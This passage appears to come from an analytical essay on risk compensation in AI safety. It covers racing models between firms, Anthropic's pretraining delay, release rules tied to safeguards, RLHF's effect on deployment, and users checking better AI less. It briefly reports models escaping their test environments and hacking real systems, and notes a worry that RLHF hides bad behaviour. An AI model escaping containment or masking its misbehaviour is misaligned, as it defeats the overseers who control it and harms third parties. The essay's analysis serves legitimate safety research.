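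A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Suppose the firms start level at the threshold, and the hazard above it (the risk of disaster per unit of time) is a constant, λ. The results are then:

permanent pacing cannot last if λ < (1 − g)(α − β)

permanent racing cannot last if λ > (1 − g)α

Either outcome can last between the two cutoffs. The first cutoff compares the hazard with the gain from racing, which depends on the extra speed (1 − g) and on how quickly profits grow when both firms advance together (α − β). If the hazard is low enough, a firm does better by racing whatever its rival does.

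Fudenberg and Koh's theorem implies that a safety gain can raise total risk, though they do not present this as risk compensation. The table uses invented values (α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5) and assumes that firms care much more about present profits than future ones.

| Hazard above the threshold (λ) | What can last | Chance of disaster in one unit of time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Pacing, but not permanent racing | 0 if they pace |
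| 0.6 | Either | 0 if they pace, 45% if they race |
| 0.3 | Racing only | 26% |
| 0.06 | Racing only | 6% |

The effect of halving the hazard from 0.6 to 0.3 depends on whether the firms were already racing. If they were, the risk falls from 45% to 26%. If they were pacing, the safety gain leads them to start racing, and the risk rises from zero to 26%.

In this model, research that extends what developers can build safely favours restraint, while research that only makes going too far less deadly can undermine it. Faster research of the first kind raises g, which lowers both cutoffs and makes pacing easier to sustain. With g at 0.8 instead of 0.5, firms facing a hazard of 0.3 could pace again. Real firms, however, don't know exactly where the threshold lies. The model's firms also care about a disaster only because it would end their profits, and firms that cared about the harm to others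 as well would find pacing easier.

The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes another model, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn. According to the summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a more fragmented industry in this model shifts its resources towards speed. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that the effect of cheaper computing power on safety depends on whether safety or performance improves faster as developers use more of it. A subsidy can also increase safety if it gives one developer such a large advantage that its rivals give up risky competition.

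A developer that is behind may respond differently from one that is ahead. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model rival states and find that the laggard often holds back. If the rivalry is only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, it does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. But in the laboratory game reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than players who were ahead. Once both sides had chosen it, players tended to keep choosing it. Winners still made more unsafe choices overall than losers, so players who were behind were not the only ones taking risks. A game for individual players is weak evidence about companies, but it gives some reason to doubt that laggards will hold back.

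*AI Safety* (2024), a philosophy paper, makes a broader argument that safety measures could do harm even if nobody changes their behaviour. It gives the example of a climber who is certain to fall. Chalk on her hands helps her climb higher first, so the fall injures her more. Similarly, a safety measure might delay an AI system's first serious failure until the system is powerful enough to make it catastrophic. This conclusion follows only if the failure is inevitable and delay makes it worse. The argument does not apply to a measure that prevents the failure or gives people time to learn how to prevent it.

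### Do developers meet the conditions for offsetting?

Developers easily meet Hedlund's first condition, noticing the protection, because they run the safety tests themselves. When the results improve, they also have good reason to feel safer, which is the second condition. Their confidence may be misplaced, since a test can miss a danger that appears only in real use. But they study their systems' failures as part of their job, while a girl vaccinated at school gets no regular report on her own cancer risk.

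The motive is also strong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to those that put speed first. Safety work recently slowed Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. In November 2026 it delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called the delay very substantial because leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

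Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The company had been publicly traded for less than two weeks, and one morning's trading can't show how a longer delay would affect its sales. Still, the rise suggests that a developer can sometimes profit from looking careful, which would weaken the motive to use every safety gain to move faster.

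Developers can also act on their motives, since they control training, internal use and release. A system can cause harm during internal use, before the public sees it. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that models from several companies escaped their test environments in the summer of 2026 and in some cases hacked real systems. A developer that trusts its monitoring might give such models more freedom inside the company, and outsiders might never hear about it.

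Another condition, the one best supported in the previous section, is that fear of the particular harm had been restraining people. Some developers do hold back. Amodei wrote, in a passage quoted by CyberScoop, that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, were not good enough. It had also limited its staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. Better filters should therefore lead directly to more releases, although for a developer that would have released the models anyway, they would simply reduce harm.

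Restraint varies even within one company. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts its own interests and sometimes doesn't. According to Nolan, several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in the preceding months, some because they thought it was pushing the industry towards AI that improves itself.

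Chips, electricity and skilled staff also limit how fast developers can train larger models, whatever they believe about safety. Developers have much more room to take risks in how they use an existing model. A company can open it to millions more people, connect it to bank accounts or let it work unsupervised, often within days.

A safety gain may also leave other harms unaddressed. A filter against biological weapons doesn't stop a system from deceiving its operators or giving bad medical advice. If the filter leads to wider release, those harms can increase, as syphilis can when men on PrEP use condoms less. This spillover harm is probably the most likely kind of loss, because developers can see that the filter works and still overlook what it doesn't cover.

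Outside scrutiny could limit risk compensation. Anthropic has given independent evaluators access similar to that of its employees, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest that such evaluators make it easier to sustain an understanding to go slowly. A company that can advance in secret can build a lead before its rival reacts, so the longer its progress stays hidden, the more tempting it is to break the understanding. Monitoring after release could catch problems early, much as regular STI screening alongside PrEP catches infections early even if exposure has risen. Neither is guaranteed to work, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds only limited evidence on how well voluntary safety measures work in the long run.

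Sharing safety research could make AI safer, but it could also speed up development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which companies adopt each other's published safety techniques and compete for staff by behaving responsibly. Amodei acknowledges that a company influences others more when it leads the field, and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's example draws others into the race for more powerful AI as well as the race for safety. Risk compensation would add to that problem if companies used the shared techniques to justify going faster.

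### When a rule ties release to safety

Some developers add safeguards so that they can release a model to more people. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two versions of the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, which, the company wrote, "allows us to make it available to all users". Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

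Whether this counts as a loss depends on what the company would otherwise have done. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model would cause 100 units of harm a year if everyone could use it without safeguards, and that a rule forbids release if expected harm exceeds 10. Safeguards that prevent 95% of the harm reduce it to 5, so the company releases the model. Harm is then 95 units lower than if the company had released the model without safeguards, but 5 units higher than if it had not released the model at all, even though it followed the rule.

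The second comparison leaves out the model's benefits. If the model helps doctors and engineers enough, 5 units of harm may be worth accepting. Underhill's similar argument about PrEP is weaker when applied to AI, because the people who benefit from AI are often not the people it harms.

A developer that always releases up to a fixed limit behaves rather like the thermostat in risk homeostasis theory, because it responds to better safeguards by releasing more until harm is back at the limit. But people set this limit deliberately, and a company or government can lower it. The rule can also stop a release, as Anthropic's pause shows. Ordinary risk compensation has no such protection, because nobody has agreed how much risk is too much.

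Such a rule is only as good as the safety measurements it relies on. Amodei wants legislation that would let the government block frontier models that pose an unacceptable risk. According to CyberScoop, he is open to limits on computing power for AI research but prefers to block models that lack matching safeguards, because this rewards companies for building safer technology. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the forecaster Lifland (2026) prefers the limits on computing power. Lifland supports the power to block models but expects disputes over which ones are safe enough, because risk assessment is still immature.

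In terms of risk compensation, each side has identified a real advantage. Blocking unsafe models gives companies a reason to do safety research, but it also lets them use every apparent safety gain to justify the next release, so they benefit from optimistic assessments. A limit on computing power slows research however safe a company believes its systems are, but it gives companies less reason to improve safety and does not by itself prevent them from releasing an existing model too widely.

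The timing of a pause also affects how much it restrains a developer. Lifland and colleagues modelled Anthropic's delay to pretraining, during which other research continues, and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they thought this slightly too low. Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research on improving later models. The group estimated that if Anthropic kept this up as AI took over more of the research, AI would fully automate AI research about two weeks later than it otherwise would. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for legislation would delay that point by about two months.

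These figures are very uncertain because they come from a model of a process that hasn't happened yet. They are compatible with Amodei's view that six weeks is a lot, because he meant a lot for a company's position relative to its rivals. But they suggest that safety work can catch up only slightly during such pauses. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called for slower capabilities progress so that risk prevention would have time to keep up.

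### Did training from human feedback mainly speed up deployment?

AI researchers have argued for years about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a well-known safety technique, did more to speed up AI development than to make AI safe. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind of answers people preferred. RLHF made chatbots more helpful and less likely to produce offensive or dangerous text.

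Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), defended the work in a 2023 post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought it had little effect on the pace of AI, because training models to imitate good examples worked nearly as well at the time and companies would soon have adopted human feedback anyway. He also argued that avoiding the technique might have led people to underestimate what the models could do and then face a more sudden jump in capabilities. He saw the work as a simple first step that researchers needed before they could study harder alignment problems.

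Critics gave more weight to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022 after training it with human feedback. Its success attracted investment and set off a race among large technology companies. If human feedback made the difference between an awkward research tool and a popular product, a modest technical advance could have had a large effect on that race. Some critics also worried that the technique hid bad behaviour without removing its causes, making systems look safer than they were.

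Human feedback made models more useful, which would have increased sales even if no developer had felt any safer. It may also have reassured developers that a public release wouldn't embarrass them or hurt anyone, and only this second effect is risk compensation. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) had already warned about the first. A researcher can improve a safety score by making a system safer at the same level of ability or by making it more capable in general, and greater capability may bring other dangers closer. The paper recommended that researchers report the effects of their work on both safety and general capability.

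We can't tell from the history how large either effect was, because nobody can observe the same companies without human feedback. Christiano's point about alternatives is strong, since a company eager to release a chatbot could have used imitation and cruder filters. But it doesn't fully answer the critics, because releasing a popular product even a few months earlier can change how rivals invest. Human feedback plausibly brought some deployment forward, but neither side had the evidence needed to show that this was its main effect.

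Improving the performance of safer designs can also make developers less tempted to do without them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that safer designs can perform worse, and recommends improving them to narrow the gap. A developer under pressure is more likely to choose a safe design if it reduces performance by 2% rather than 30%. If the developer would otherwise have released an unsafe design of similar ability, the improvement reduces risk even though it also makes the product better.

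### Do users check safer AI less?

Users meet fewer of the conditions than developers. Most never see a misuse filter operate and don't know whether a company has improved its monitoring. They do notice when answers become more accurate, just as drivers notice better brakes. They also have an everyday motive to check answers less, because checking takes time. At home nobody stops them from skipping it, though at work an employer or regulator may still require a second look.

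The best evidence that people take less care when AI is better comes from a field experiment with professional recruiters. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 of them to assess 44 CVs each and randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations they received. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort, spent less time on the CVs and were more likely to accept the AI's choice automatically. They were also less accurate than those with the worse AI, so the extra reliance more than offset the better AI's advantage in this task. However, the experiment varied accuracy, and people may respond differently to a system that is merely less likely to do something dangerous.

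A later survey found a similar pattern in office work. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, asked 319 people about 936 occasions when they had used AI at work. People more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while people more confident in their own abilities reported more. These are self-reports at a single point in time, so easy tasks could explain part of the link, since people may trust AI with simple work and also see little need to think hard about it.

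Users can check fewer of an AI agent's steps and still supervise it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users of its coding agent let it act without their approval for each action in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have moved from approving every action to watching and stepping in when something looked wrong. This could be a sensible use of their time if they can still spot serious mistakes and the agent acts slowly enough for them to stop it.

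How much harm less checking does depends on how careful people were before. If an AI makes errors in a share x of its answers, people check a share u of the answers, and every check works, then:

errors that get through = x(1 − u)

Suppose that x falls from 10% to 5%. A user who had checked 80% of answers let through errors in 2% of all answers. That rate stays the same if the user now checks 60%, and rises if the user checks any less, reaching 3% at 40%. A user who had checked only 20% let through errors in 8%, and could now stop checking altogether and let through only 5%. Careful users, like careful developers, therefore have the most to lose by relaxing.

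The calculation treats all errors as equally serious. An AI that no longer makes small, obvious mistakes may still make rare, serious ones, and people who no longer see the small ones get less practice at checking for errors. Employers could test for this by planting known errors in AI output and measuring how many their staff catch as the system improves.

### What if developers overestimate the gain?

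The break-even formula from the first section applies to AI if harm is proportional to use. For example, if a safety gain halves the harm from each use of a system, total harm returns to its old level when use doubles. If the developers wrongly believe the gain cut harm per use by 90% and triple the system's use, total harm rises to 1.5 times its old level.

| | What developers believe | What happens |
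|---|---|---|
| Harm per use, compared with before | 10% | 50% |
| Use, compared with before | 3 times | 3 times |
| Total harm, compared with before | 30% | 150% |
| Offset | 22% | 200% |
| Use at which the gain is cancelled | 10 times | 2 times |

The developers think they have kept most of the benefit, but total harm has risen by half. They expanded use to less than a third of the level at which they thought the gain would disappear, so they were not reckless by their own estimate, but they had overestimated the gain. Circumcised men in the trials could not make this mistake as easily, because researchers eventually counted infections and told everyone how well the operation worked.

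Developers can reduce this danger by expanding in stages. If use first rises by half, total harm in the example falls to 75% of its old level, not the 15% they expected. They should notice a gap that large before they triple use. This works only for harms that are frequent enough to count and appear quickly enough, such as fraud or faulty code.

The comparison with sexual health has limits even where the same arithmetic applies. A company's behavior depends on its managers, investors and rivals as well as on how safe anyone feels. A man on PrEP bears much of the risk he takes, but many of AI's potential harms fall on third parties, so fear of those harms may restrain a developer less. Researchers could also learn from each HIV infection how well protection was working, whereas a single AI catastrophe would leave no earlier cases to learn from.
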